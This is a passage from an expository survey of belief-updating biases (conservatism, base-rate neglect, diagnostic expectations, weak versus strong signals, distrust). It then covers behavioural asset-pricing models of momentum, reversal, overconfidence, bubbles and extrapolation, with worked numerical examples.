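If both exponents are 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. An exponent below 1 means the person gives that term too little weight, and an exponent above 1 means too much. In the urn experiment the prior odds are 1 to 1, so $\alpha$ makes no difference. An answer of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so $29.6^{\gamma} = 3$ and $\gamma = \ln 3/\ln 29.6$, or about 0.32. An answer of 0.7 means $\gamma$ is exactly 1/4, as if the person had seen a single blue chip instead of twelve chips with four more blues than greens.

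Psychologists call a $\gamma$ below 1 conservatism. The standard review of the evidence is Benjamin's *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018, final version 2019). For problems with two hypotheses and two equally informative signals, it covers 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers and concludes that "underinference is by far the dominant direction of bias". It also finds that the bias is worse when each signal is more informative. *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) discusses one possible reason, which is that people dislike holding beliefs close to certainty. This dislike would have little effect after one chip but a large effect after twelve.

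An $\alpha$ below 1 is called base-rate neglect. The base rate is how common something is before any evidence about the particular case. Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated the neglect in 1973 with a description of a man called Jack, who is careful and conservative, has no interest in politics, and likes carpentry and mathematical puzzles. They told one group that the description was drawn at random from a pile of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another group that the pile held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. However much people think Jack sounds like an engineer, the odds that he is one should be about 5.4 times higher in the first group. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019) report in *Base-Rate Neglect* that, over Jack and four similar descriptions, the average probabilities given for an engineer were 55% in the first group and 50% in the second. Those odds are only 1.2 times higher in the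 first group, which implies an $\alpha$ of about 0.12.

Base-rate neglect can make an investor less confident after seeing favourable evidence. Suppose an investor is 90% sure that a firm is good, and then sees weak evidence in the firm's favour, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 0.93. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\gamma$ at 1, it falls to 0.82, because discounting the old belief lowers the probability by more than the new evidence raises it. If the investor discounts old beliefs each time news arrives, old news gradually stops counting, and certainty becomes impossible. In the urn experiment, such a person could see only blue chips for ever and never go above 0.84. Their beliefs would swing too much in the short run but be too moderate on average.

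Either error can also make the other hard to detect. Suppose a firm's prior odds are 1 to 9 and the news favours it by 9 to 1, so the correct probability is 0.5. Someone with an $\alpha$ of 0.6 and a $\gamma$ of 0.8 underweights both the prior and the news but arrives at 0.61. A researcher who assumed that this person weighted the prior correctly would estimate $\gamma$ at 1.2 and report overreaction to news. Benjamin and colleagues argue from older experimental data that people do underweight both, so any estimate of one exponent must allow for the other.

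### Representativeness and small samples

Kahneman and Tversky explained answers like those about Jack by representativeness. People judge how likely Jack is to be an engineer by how much he resembles one, which does not depend on the number of engineers in the pile. The same habit can lead people to violate elementary logic. Kahneman and Tversky described Linda, a woman of 31 who had campaigned against discrimination and nuclear power as a student. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

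Representativeness also suggests that people expect a short sequence to resemble its source, a tendency Kahneman and Tversky called belief in the law of small numbers. The actual law, the law of large numbers, applies only to long sequences. Someone who holds this belief and knows that a coin is fair will expect tails after a run of heads. If they do not know the source, they will conclude too much about it from a short sequence.

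Matthew Rabin put both effects into one model in 2002. Suppose an average fund manager beats the market in half of all years and a skilled one in 70%. Rabin's investor imagines that each manager's results are drawn without replacement from a small urn. If the urn holds ten results, an average manager has two good years in a row with probability 5/10 × 4/9, or 0.22, instead of 0.25. A skilled manager does so with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 0.47, instead of 0.49. The investor therefore believes that two good years favour skill by 2.1 to 1, when the true ratio is 1.96 to 1.

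The evidence for this second effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Benjamin concluded that people generally infer too little, even from small samples. Laboratory experiments find this conservatism more often than over-inference, which is a difficulty for any theory of financial markets that depends on investors reading too much into a few good years.

### Three ways to model a mistaken belief

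Grether's formula changes the updating rule, so the person knows how many chips each urn holds but combines the numbers wrongly. Rabin's investor uses Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumes that managers' results are drawn from small urns. A modeller can also leave out updating and assume a forecasting formula, for example that investors expect next year's return to be a weighted average of recent returns. Such a formula is easy to use and to compare with surveys, but by itself it does not explain why anyone would forecast that way.

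Rabin's investor is a quasi-Bayesian agent, who applies Bayes' rule correctly to a wrong model of the data and never abandons that model. The investor in a 1998 model by Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny is also quasi-Bayesian, being sure that earnings switch between two patterns when they follow neither. Such agents are non-Bayesian only in a loose sense, though economists often call them that, because Bayes' rule prescribes how to revise probabilities but not which possibilities a person must consider. The quasi-Bayesian errs by giving the truth a prior probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.

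This is also the only important difference between a quasi-Bayesian and the rational learners of the previous section. Benjamin and colleagues note that a Bayesian who thought the correct model even slightly possible would generally learn it in the end. They add that complete dogmatism is an extreme assumption, though perhaps a fair approximation for someone with strong opinions and limited time. Base-rate neglect is another explanation of why people fail to learn. Someone who neglects base rates may consider the correct model and often find it likely, but will lose confidence in it whenever recent events happen to favour another.

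As the first section showed, a wrong rule and a wrong model can lead to the same belief. A person who says 0.75 in the urn experiment might have a $\gamma$ of 0.32, or might be a perfect Bayesian who thinks the urns are split about 57 to 43 instead of 70 to 30. With two hypotheses, almost every reaction to news is consistent with Bayes' rule under some model. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, cite a proof by Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv which implies that this holds whenever the person's starting belief lies strictly between the lowest and highest of their possible later beliefs.

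Even so, the distinction affects whether a trader can exploit a person. Someone who follows Grether's rule may prefer one investment to another when they know which of two sources some news came from, whichever source it is, yet prefer the second investment when they do not know. A trader could charge them a small fee to switch, then reveal the source and let them switch back. Someone who applies Bayes' rule to a wrong model can lose money through bad forecasts but cannot be exploited in this way.

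### Diagnostic expectations

The most widely used forecasting formula in recent behavioural finance is diagnostic expectations, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer introduced in a 2018 article on credit cycles. It starts from representativeness. After some news, people think most readily of the outcomes that the news has made more likely, and so they exaggerate the probability of those outcomes:

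$$P^{\theta}(A\mid\text{news})\;\propto\;P(A\mid\text{news})\times\left(\frac{P(A\mid\text{news})}{P(A\mid\text{no news})}\right)^{\theta}$$

The parameter $\theta$ measures the distortion, and the belief is correct when $\theta$ is zero. In the first section's example, good news about a firm raised the probability that the firm is good from 0.5 to 0.7. With $\theta$ at 1, a diagnostic investor multiplies 0.7 by 0.7/0.5 and 0.3 by 0.3/0.5, rescales the results to sum to 1, and gets a probability of 0.84 that the firm is good. With only two possibilities, the diagnostic formula is the same as Grether's with $\alpha$ at 1 and $\gamma$ at $1+\theta$.

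For quantities such as earnings, the formula becomes very simple. Suppose that $x_t$ is the amount by which earnings differ from normal, that a fraction $\rho$ of this difference survives into the next year, and that the shocks follow a normal distribution. Then, as Guo (2026), in *On the Identification of Diagnostic Expectations*, sets it out,

$$E^{\theta}_t[x_{t+1}]=E_t[x_{t+1}]+\theta\left(E_t[x_{t+1}]-E_{t-1}[x_{t+1}]\right)$$

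where $E_t$ is the rational forecast at time $t$. A diagnostic forecaster takes the rational forecast and adds $\theta$ times its latest revision.

Suppose earnings were normal last year and have just jumped by 10, with $\rho$ at 0.8 and $\theta$ at 1. The rational forecast for next year rises by 8, while the diagnostic forecast rises by 8 + 1 × (8 − 0) = 16, more than the jump itself. If no further shock occurs, earnings next year are 8 above normal, half of what the investor expected. The forecast for the year after that falls from 12.8 to 6.4, although nothing bad has happened to the firm. A price that follows such forecasts will rise too far and then fall, as in the long-term reversals of share prices.

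The main criticism of the formula, from Frydman and Frydman's *Why Diagnostic Expectations Cannot Replace REH* (2022), is that it assumes the overreaction it seems to explain. REH is the rational expectations hypothesis. Representativeness always involves a comparison. Linda seems like a feminist bank teller compared with women who were never activists, and the experimenter prompts that comparison by the way he describes her. Nobody sets up a comparison for investors in a market. The formula assumes that they compare the present with what a perfectly rational forecaster expected one period ago, so the distortion always has the same sign as the news. Kahneman and Tversky had written that no general definition of representativeness was available.

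A different comparison can reverse the result. Suppose investors compare the rational forecast with one from a mistaken model in which 90% of any change in earnings persists. After the jump of 10, the mistaken model gives a forecast of 9, while the rational forecast is 8. With $\theta$ still at 1, the diagnostic forecast is 8 + 1 × (8 − 9) = 7, so investors underreact. Frydman and Frydman build a fuller version, in which the mistaken model switches between states as in Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, and find overreaction in some periods and underreaction in others.

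This is a good objection to treating the formula as a universal law of expectations. It is less damaging to the formula as a hypothesis, because a theory that always implies overreaction can be tested and rejected, as Fama demanded. Guo shows that it can also be tested on data about the whole economy. In two standard macroeconomic models, no version with rational expectations could reproduce the behaviour of output, inflation and interest rates that diagnostic expectations imply.

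The diagnostic formula only partly matches how people forecast. With $\theta$ at 1, the response to a shock is exactly double the rational one, however persistent the variable is and however distant the date. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that surveys of forecasters show more overreaction than underreaction overall. But overreaction is greater for distant dates and for variables whose changes fade quickly, while underreaction is more common for near dates and persistent variables. A fixed $\theta$ cannot produce that variation. On the urn problem, the formula implies a $\gamma$ of 2, but people's answers imply a $\gamma$ of about a third.

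### Weak signals and strong signals

Laboratory experiments mostly find underreaction, while financial data often suggest overreaction. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) offer an explanation similar to the one Graeber and colleagues gave for uneven reactions to earnings. People who know the direction of news but are unsure of its strength move their estimate of that strength towards a moderate value, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. In the older studies that Benjamin reviewed, when people saw just one signal, it was always at least 60% accurate, so the evidence didn't cover weak signals.

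Augenblick and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the evidence. In March 2021, 500 people recruited online saw one card from a green or purple deck, each equally likely, and estimated the probability that it came from each deck. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in proportions that made a card's suit between 50.5% and 95.3% accurate as a sign of which deck it came from. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so the arithmetic was awkward. Five randomly chosen participants could win up to $100 for accurate estimates.

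People treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong signals as about two-thirds as strong. If $S$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the average perceived strength was close to

$$\hat S = 0.88\times S^{0.76}$$

On this curve, a card that should raise a belief from 0.5 to 0.51 raises it to about 0.52, and a card that should raise it to 0.95 raises it only to 0.88. People overreact to cards with an accuracy below about 64% and underreact to more accurate ones. The pattern was stronger among people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and it weakened with practice.

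For evidence as strong as the twelve chips, the same curve gives about 0.90, still well above the 0.7 to 0.8 that people say. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the number of chips, since Augenblick and colleagues also confirmed an older finding that people respond less to several signals than to a single signal of the same total strength.

In a second experiment, with another 500 people, the prior probability of the green deck was a half, a third or a quarter. The result for weak and strong signals was the same as in the first experiment. Base-rate neglect was slight, with an average weight on the prior of 0.98, far from the 0.12 implied by the experiment with engineers and lawyers. The likely reason is that a vivid description of a man draws attention away from the base rate more than the suit of a playing card does, although no experiment here compares the two directly. A third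 experiment replaced cards with basketball. Five hundred fans estimated a team's chance of winning after each event in an imaginary game. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted to them in the fourth, when a basket has a larger effect on the chance of winning.

In real markets nobody knows the correct probability, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property of Bayesian beliefs. A belief's movement is the sum of its squared changes, and uncertainty about a yes-or-no event is measured by $p(1-p)$. On average, a Bayesian's beliefs should move as much as uncertainty falls. For example, the investor starts at 0.5, correctly moves to 0.7 or 0.3 after news, and finally learns the truth. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, and average movement is 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. An investor who jumps to 0.85 or 0.15 on the same news has average movement of 0.355, and one who goes only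 to 0.6 or 0.4 has 0.23. Excess movement is therefore a sign of overreaction, even if the researcher doesn't know what the news was.

They applied this test to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to about twenty years of prices for options on the Standard and Poor's 500 index. News about an event's outcome is usually weak when the event is far off and stronger as it approaches. In both markets, the beliefs implied by prices moved too much early on. In the last two weeks before an option expired, these beliefs moved by the right amount or too little. It matters that the pattern also appears where the stakes are high, but this evidence is less direct than the experiments, because time is only a stand-in for the strength of the news, and because an option's price reflects how much investors value money in each state as well as how likely they think the state is.

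It may also help explain the old puzzle of drift and reversal in stock prices. Augenblick and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that investors underreact to an earnings announcement because it is strong news about a firm's near future, and overreact to a run of good announcements because it is weak news about the distant future.

### Complicated problems and different questions

Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on how many possibilities they must consider, not only on the strength of the signal. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, also used bags of coloured balls but varied the number of possible bags from two to eleven. With two equally likely bags, people underreacted as usual. With three, a majority overreacted at every signal strength tested, and both the share of people who overreacted and the size of the error kept growing as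 the number of bags rose to eleven.

Their explanation again relies on representativeness. Suppose an asset is of one of five equally likely types, whose chances of a price rise are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%. The price rises. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the best type only from 0.20 to 0.28, since assets of the middling types also rise often. But five types are hard to keep in mind, and a price rise most readily suggests the best one, so people give it too much weight. They then process the news imprecisely, which makes them respond too little. With only two types, people are less likely to neglect one, so the imprecision has the larger effect and they underreact. Ba and colleagues report that neither limitation alone explains the data. They also found that a signal that contradicts the prior can produce overreaction even with two types, while an expected signal produces underreaction.

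Whether people underreact or overreact also depends on the question they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (2026), Tony Fan, Yucheng Liang and Cameron Peng gave people the same signals and asked some questions about the hidden state and others about future outcomes. Participants underreacted when they judged the state and overreacted when they forecast the outcome. This could happen with the firm in the first section. After one piece of good news, the probability that the firm is good is 0.7, but the probability that its next news will be good is only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A person might cautiously put the probability that the firm is good at 0.65, which is too low, and then forecast as if the firm were certainly good, putting the probability of more good news at 0.7, which is too high. Fan, Liang and Peng attribute most of the gap to people using different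 shortcuts for the two kinds of question.

Each of these results makes it harder to regard $\gamma$ as a fixed trait of a person. Even the rule about weak and strong signals has exceptions. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) shows that people who neglect one feature of a problem overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as Augenblick and colleagues found, but that people who neglect several may overreact to both. A market model with a single exponent for all news is therefore an approximation at best, and its author has to argue that the exponent fits the news in question.

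### Distrust that resembles bias

All of these experiments compare people's answers with what Bayes' rule implies if the experimenter's description is true. But participants may doubt the description, and investors have better reasons to doubt what firms and analysts tell them. Noor and Yang work out how a perfect Bayesian with such doubts would behave. This person assigns probability $\tau$ to the stated account of where the news comes from and $1-\tau$ to some alternative account. The likelihoods that enter Bayes' rule are then averages of the likelihoods under the two accounts, weighted by these probabilities.

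Suppose an investor hears that good firms produce good news with probability 0.7 and bad firms with probability 0.3. The investor trusts this only with probability 0.6, and otherwise suspects that any firm produces good news half the time. The likelihoods become 0.62 and 0.38, so good news raises the belief that the firm is good from 0.5 to 0.62 instead of 0.7. This looks like conservatism to an outsider. If the investor instead suspected that the news was a perfect guide to the firm, the response would look like overreaction. If the investor suspected that signals were moderately accurate whatever the experimenter said, the result would resemble the findings of Augenblick and colleagues. For example, if the investor trusts the stated accuracy with probability $\tau = 0.8$ and otherwise assumes an accuracy of 64%, a signal with a stated accuracy of 51% moves the belief to 0.54, and one stated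 at 95% moves it to 0.89.

Distrust can make an investor who follows Bayes' rule appear to have confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports what one already thinks. Suppose the first investor begins 90% sure that the firm is good. The stated account would lead this investor to expect good news, so good news raises trust in the account from 0.6 to 0.66. Bad news is unexpected, so it lowers trust to 0.50, and the investor gives the news less weight.

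Distrust predicts a weaker response to rarer news, whereas Grether's formula predicts no change if the likelihood ratio stays the same. If the good news becomes ten times rarer for both kinds of firm, its probabilities are 0.07 and 0.03. The ratio is unchanged, so a trusting Bayesian still answers 0.7, and a person who follows Grether's formula also answers as before. The distrustful investor now finds the news hard to reconcile with the stated account, gives more weight to the alternative, and moves only to 0.53. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which people responded less, on average, when a signal was rarer but its likelihood ratio was the same. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they did not fully trust the description they were given.

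These two results suggest that some of what the urn experiments recorded as bad updating was reasonable doubt, though how much is unclear. Explaining each pattern by distrust requires a different assumption about what people believed instead, so the explanation has the same weakness as learning models with freely chosen initial beliefs. It also explains little about the Jack and Linda results. Doubts about the experimenter might explain why people ignored the number of engineers in the pile when judging Jack, but they cannot make Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

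## Market models in which investors hold mistaken beliefs

A market model built on mistaken beliefs must specify what investors expect and how their expectations set the price. In the simplest models, all investors make the same mistake and are indifferent to risk, so the price is the discounted value of the payments they wrongly expect. Other models add a second group of traders, who hold different beliefs and take the other side of each trade. All of these models depend on limits to arbitrage, since rational traders with unlimited capital would remove the errors from prices. Economists designed most of the models to explain why share prices drift for months and then reverse over years.

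### Earnings that seem to reverse or to trend

*A model of investor sentiment* (Barberis, Shleifer and Vishny, 1998) describes a firm whose earnings follow a random walk. Each year they rise or fall by a fixed amount with equal probability, whatever happened the year before. Today's earnings are therefore the best forecast for every future year. The firm pays out all it earns, so the correct price is today's earnings divided by the discount rate.

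The investor does not know this, and believes that earnings are always in one of two regimes. In the reversing regime, a rise is usually followed by a fall. In the trending regime, a rise is usually followed by another rise. The investor's beliefs consist of three tables of probabilities, in which the row is the present state and the column is next year's:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}\pi_L & 1-\pi_L\\ 1-\pi_L & \pi_L\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{reversing}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}\pi_H & 1-\pi_H\\ 1-\pi_H & \pi_H\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{trending}}\qquad \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1-\lambda_1 & \lambda_1\\ \lambda_2 & 1-\lambda_2\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{change of regime}}$$

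In the first two tables, the first row and column stand for a rise in earnings and the second for a fall. In the third table, the first row and column stand for the reversing regime and the second for the trending regime. In their main example, Barberis and colleagues set $\pi_L$ to 1/3, $\pi_H$ to 3/4, $\lambda_1$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.3. With these values, the investor expects earnings to spend three-quarters of the time in the reversing regime.

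Each year the investor works out which regime is in force. Let $q$ be the probability that the latest change in earnings came from the reversing regime. The probability that the next change will come from it is $r=0.9q+0.3(1-q)$. If the next change has the same sign as the last, Bayes' rule gives

$$q'=\frac{\pi_L\,r}{\pi_L\,r+\pi_H\,(1-r)}.$$

If the sign is different, $1-\pi_L$ and $1-\pi_H$ replace $\pi_L$ and $\pi_H$.

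Suppose earnings have just fallen to 10, the discount rate is 10% and $q$ is 0.75. Earnings then rise by 1 a year for five years. The first rise reverses the fall, as the investor expected, so $q$ goes up to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.0625) = 0.89. The second rise is more typical of a trend, so $q$ drops to 0.69. The full run follows.

| Rises in a row | Probability of reversing regime | Investor's probability of another rise | Correct price | Actual price |
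|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 110 | 108.8 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 120 | 120.0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 130 | 130.9 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 140 | 141.5 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 150 | 151.9 |

(After three rises the price is already too high, although the investor thinks another rise slightly less likely than a fall. The price also depends on forecasts for all the later years.)

After one rise in earnings, the investor half expects the gain to disappear, so the price is too low. The next earnings change will take the price to 120.0 or 101.4 with equal probability, an average gain of 1.9. This underreaction resembles post-earnings-announcement drift. After five rises, the investor overreacts to the string of good news and expects a sixth. If earnings rise again, the price goes up by only 10.2, but if they fall, it drops by 11.6, for an average loss of 0.7.

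The investor applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout but, as a quasi-Bayesian agent, never considers a random walk and so never discovers the truth.

Barberis and colleagues then simulated six years of earnings for 2,000 firms. Firms whose earnings had just risen returned 3.9 percentage points more over the next year than firms whose earnings had just fallen. The gap was 1.3 points after two changes in the same direction, −0.7 after three, and −3.1 after four. Sorting the same firms by past returns produced momentum after one year and reversal after four. The pattern depends on $\pi_L$ and $\pi_H$. If both are high, the investor expects trends in either regime and only overreacts, and if both are low, the investor only underreacts.

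The reversing regime stands for conservatism and the trending regime for representativeness. The link to psychology is loose, though, because no experiment shows how many good years people must see before they believe in a trend. Barberis and colleagues therefore describe their model as motivated by the psychological evidence rather than derived from it.

Barberis and colleagues also report that share prices of firms with several years of excellent earnings still underreact to the next quarterly surprise. Their model cannot explain this, because its investor would overreact. A related finding, which seems less damaging, is that share prices keep falling after a dividend cut. This again suggests underreaction, even though firms usually cut dividends after a run of bad earnings. Barberis and colleagues reply that investors may see a trend only in a series of similar figures, such as earnings,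 and may not treat a dividend cut as the next item in the series.

Later evidence raised a more serious problem for the idea that investors extrapolate earnings. If they do, firms whose earnings have grown quickly should have low returns afterwards. Barberis cites a 2006 study by Kent Daniel and Sheridan Titman, who compared American firms and found no such relation. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson did find it in the shipping industry, where high earnings came before low returns. Investors may extrapolate earnings only in some conditions, but nobody has established which.

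The broader idea that prices go wrong because investors forecast earnings badly has better support. *Behavioral Finance at 40* (Barberis, 2025) describes work by Pedro Bordalo and colleagues that used analysts' forecasts to measure investors' expectations. Revisions to these forecasts could account for all the extra return on cheap shares and small firms. Cheap shares did well because analysts had been too pessimistic about them and later raised their forecasts. But causation may run the other way, with analysts raising their forecasts because the price has gone up.

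### Overconfidence in private information

Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam proposed the other behavioural model of 1998 in *Investor Psychology and Security Market Under- and Overreactions*. They assume that investors overestimate the precision of information they have gathered themselves, but correctly judge the precision of information that everyone receives. They reason that people are most confident about work they are personally involved in. They also point to evidence that overconfidence is worse in tasks that require judgment and give slow, unclear feedback, and valuing shares fits that description fairly well.

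The model has four dates. Investors start with the same beliefs, some of them then receive a private signal, a public signal follows, and finally everyone learns what the share is worth. The private signal is $s_1=v+e$, where $v$ is the true value, measured from its average, and $e$ is noise. If $v$ has variance $\sigma_v^2$ and investors believe that the noise has variance $\sigma_C^2$, the price after the private signal is

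$$P_1=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_C^2}\,s_1.$$

Suppose an asset's value and the noise in a signal about it both have variance 100, but investors think the noise has a variance of only 25. A signal of 10 then raises the price by 8, when it should raise it by 5.

Public news then corrects part of the error. If the public signal also has a noise variance of 100, it should get a weight of one third, but investors give it only one sixth because they trust their own research too much. The public signal averages 5, so the price falls on average from 8 to 7.5. It reaches 5 only when the true value becomes known. Prices therefore overreact to private information and underreact to public information.

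This accounts for excess volatility and long-term reversal, but not yet for momentum, since the price begins to fall as soon as public news arrives. Daniel and colleagues therefore add biased self-attribution, the tendency to credit oneself for success and blame bad luck for failure. Investors become more confident when public news supports their research, but hardly less confident when it contradicts their research. Suppose a newspaper story contains almost no information and is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. After a favourable story, investors reduce their estimate of the noise variance from 25 to 10, and the price rises to 9.1. After an unfavourable one, the price stays at 8. On average, the price rises from 8 to about 8.5 and later falls to 5, which is momentum followed by reversal.

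An investor with a fixed but exaggerated view of their own skill is a quasi-Bayesian agent, like the investor in the 1998 earnings model, but one who learns about that skill from successes and not from failures violates Bayes' rule.

The theory also covers voluntary announcements by firms. Managers tend to buy back shares when they think the market has undervalued them, so a buyback reveals an error that investors have not yet corrected, and the price should continue to rise afterwards. Daniel and colleagues note that the model of reversing and trending earnings does not deal with such occasional events. Their own theory also fits the finding that past earnings growth fails to predict returns. If investors overreact to their own interpretation of a firm's prospects, their error will barely show up in the firm's accounts. But the theory is hard to test because researchers cannot see investors'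 private signals.

### Disagreement, trading volume and bubbles

Overconfidence is most useful for explaining why people trade so much. According to figures from 2008 that Barberis cites, more than the entire value of the American stock market had changed hands each year since 1998. Some people trade because they need cash or want to reduce their taxes, but these motives probably explain little of this volume, so most of it must come from disagreement about future prices.

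Suppose a rational investor studies a firm and concludes that its shares are worth 20, but sees that they cost 15. The investor infers that other people have found worse news, and lowers the estimate. If everyone reasons this way, differences in information produce little trade, as Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey showed in 1982. Different starting beliefs can produce more trade, but if investors then see the same news for long enough, their beliefs converge and trading declines. Overconfident investors keep trading because each thinks their own information is better than the information reflected in the price.

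The evidence that overconfident people trade more is quite good. Mark Grinblatt and Matti Keloharju used tests that Finnish men take when they begin military service to compare each man's stated confidence with the confidence that his aptitude results justified. Men who were overconfident at 19 or 20 traded shares more often years later. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 78,000 customers of an American broker from 1991 to 1997 and found that men, who are on average more overconfident than women, traded more and earned less after costs. The Finnish result is more convincing, because men and women differ in ways other than overconfidence.

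Disagreement among investors can make a share overpriced when short selling is impossible. Suppose half of investors think a share is worth 120 and half think it is worth 80. If short selling is possible, the optimists buy, the pessimists sell short, and the price may settle near 100. If it is impossible, the pessimists can only stay away, and the optimists may set the price at 120. Edward Miller described this effect in 1977.

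A year later, Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed that the price can exceed even the optimists' valuation. Suppose two groups of investors both think a share is worth 100 today. Tomorrow each group will independently revise its valuation to 110 or 90, with equal probability. The share will then belong to whichever group values it more, so its price will be 90 only if both groups turn pessimistic, which happens a quarter of the time. The average price tomorrow is 0.75 × 110 + 0.25 × 90 = 105. Both groups are willing to pay 105 today for a share they think is worth 100, because they may be able to sell it to someone more optimistic.

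José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong turned this into a model of bubbles in 2003, in which overconfidence causes the disagreement. Two groups of investors see the same two sources of news, but each group overrates a different one. Barberis compares the sources to the editorial pages of two newspapers. Greater overconfidence makes the groups' opinions diverge more, which raises today's price. In the example, if valuations move to 120 or 80 instead, the price rises to 110. Larger swings in opinion also lead to more trading, so the theory explains why trading is usually heavy during bubbles, as it was in technology shares in the late 1990s. The model also implies that shares with more disagreement should be overpriced and have low returns afterwards. Karl Diether and colleagues found in 2003 that shares did earn less when analysts disagreed more about the firm's earnings.

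This account depends on investors having different opinions, but it does not predict who will be optimistic, about what, or when. A theory of extrapolation is more specific, since anyone can work out from past returns what an extrapolator should believe.

### Slow news and simple trend-following

Hong and Stein, in *A Unified Theory of Underreaction, Momentum Trading, and Overreaction in Asset Markets*, derive extrapolation from limits on what each trader can process. The traders in their market are either newswatchers, who study information about a firm's prospects but learn nothing from its share price, or momentum traders, who study the price but see no news. Momentum traders can use only one simple rule, based on the latest price change they have observed.

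News spreads gradually among the newswatchers. Suppose good news raises a share's value by 12, and another quarter of the newswatchers learn it each month. With no other traders, the price would rise by 3 a month for four months and then stay there. It would underreact for the first three months but never overreact.

The steady rise gives momentum traders an opportunity. In each month $t$, new momentum traders buy in proportion to the previous month's price change, hold for $j$ months and then sell. Leaving out constants, the price becomes

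$$P_t=N_t+\phi\,(P_{t-1}-P_{t-1-j}),$$

where $N_t$ is the price that newswatchers alone would set and $\phi$ measures how strongly momentum traders respond. With $j$ at 4 and $\phi$ at 0.25, the price goes through 3, 6.8, 10.7, 14.7, 15.7, 15.2, 14.1 and 12.9. It reaches the right level sooner but goes well past it.

Momentum traders who buy in the second month pay 6.8 and sell four months later at 15.2, while those who buy in the fifth month pay 15.7 and sell at 11.5. The late buyers cannot avoid this loss because they cannot tell whether news or recent buying by other momentum traders has raised the price. Each early purchase therefore misleads later traders. People keep using the strategy because it still makes money on average.

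In the full model, momentum traders choose the response $\phi$ that is best for them, given their rule and their tolerance for risk. In the baseline case, news takes 12 months to spread and momentum traders hold for 12 months. The price peaks after a year at 34.2% above the correct level. It overshoots more if momentum traders are more willing to take risks. A moderate amount of momentum trading brings prices closer to their correct level on average, but a large amount pushes them further away.

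Hong and Stein's model assumes that newswatchers and momentum traders each use only part of the available information, so neither group needs a psychological bias. Hong and Stein admit that experiments support their assumptions less well than those of the two 1998 models. The results also depend on how limited each group's information is. If newswatchers could learn from prices, the price would reflect all the news immediately. Hong and Stein suspect that much of the overreaction would vanish if momentum traders could use a long series of past price changes. The basic model also fails to explain why prices drift after an earnings announcement, since everyone hears that news on the same day.

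### Extrapolation of past returns

Later models usually just assume that some investors extrapolate, meaning that they expect recent returns to continue more than they do. Barberis gives a simple version in which extrapolators trade with fundamental traders, who buy when the price is low relative to the payment they expect from the asset. The asset makes a single payment at a final date $T$. The extrapolators' forecast of the next price change is

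$$X_t=\theta X_{t-1}+(1-\theta)(P_{t-1}-P_{t-2}),$$

a weighted average of past price changes in which older changes count for less. The parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old changes fade. Setting total demand equal to supply gives the price:

$$P_t=D_t+\frac{\mu^e}{\mu^f}X_t-\gamma\sigma^2Q\left(T-t-1+\frac{1}{\mu^f}\right)$$

Here $D_t$ is the expected payment, and $\mu^e$ and $\mu^f$ are the proportions of extrapolators and fundamental traders. The last term is a discount for risk, which depends on risk aversion $\gamma$, the variance of news $\sigma^2$ and the supply of shares $Q$.

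Suppose the two groups are the same size, $\theta$ is 0.8, and good news raises the expected payment by 10. If we ignore the discount for risk and measure changes from the old price, the price first rises to 10, the correct level. Extrapolators then expect a further rise of 0.2 × 10 = 2, and their buying takes the price to 12. Their next forecast is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, so the price stays at 12. Because the price has stopped rising, their forecast then drops to 1.6 and the price to 11.6. The price next falls to 11.2 and keeps falling towards 10.

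The rise from 10 to 12 is momentum, and the later fall is reversal. The price is also more volatile than the news justifies, and low returns follow when the price is high relative to the expected payment. If two-thirds of investors are extrapolators, the same news moves the price from 10 to 14, then 14.8, then 14.2, which looks more like a bubble. The single assumption that some investors extrapolate therefore explains several of the puzzles in the first section, and it applies equally well to houses or bonds.

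The momentum depends on extrapolators ignoring the most recent price change, as they do in the forecast above. If they respond to it at once, the price jumps to 12.5 and then falls to 11.9, so there is reversal but no momentum. Barberis admits that the practical reason for the delay is to obtain momentum, but suggests that investors may take time to notice a price change or act on it. This is plausible for houses, whose prices become known slowly and which take months to buy, but less so for shares, which anyone can check and trade in seconds.

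The delay also explains how trend-following can be profitable while extrapolation is a mistake. A momentum trader buys at 10, as soon as the price has risen, and can sell at 12 to extrapolators, who lose money.

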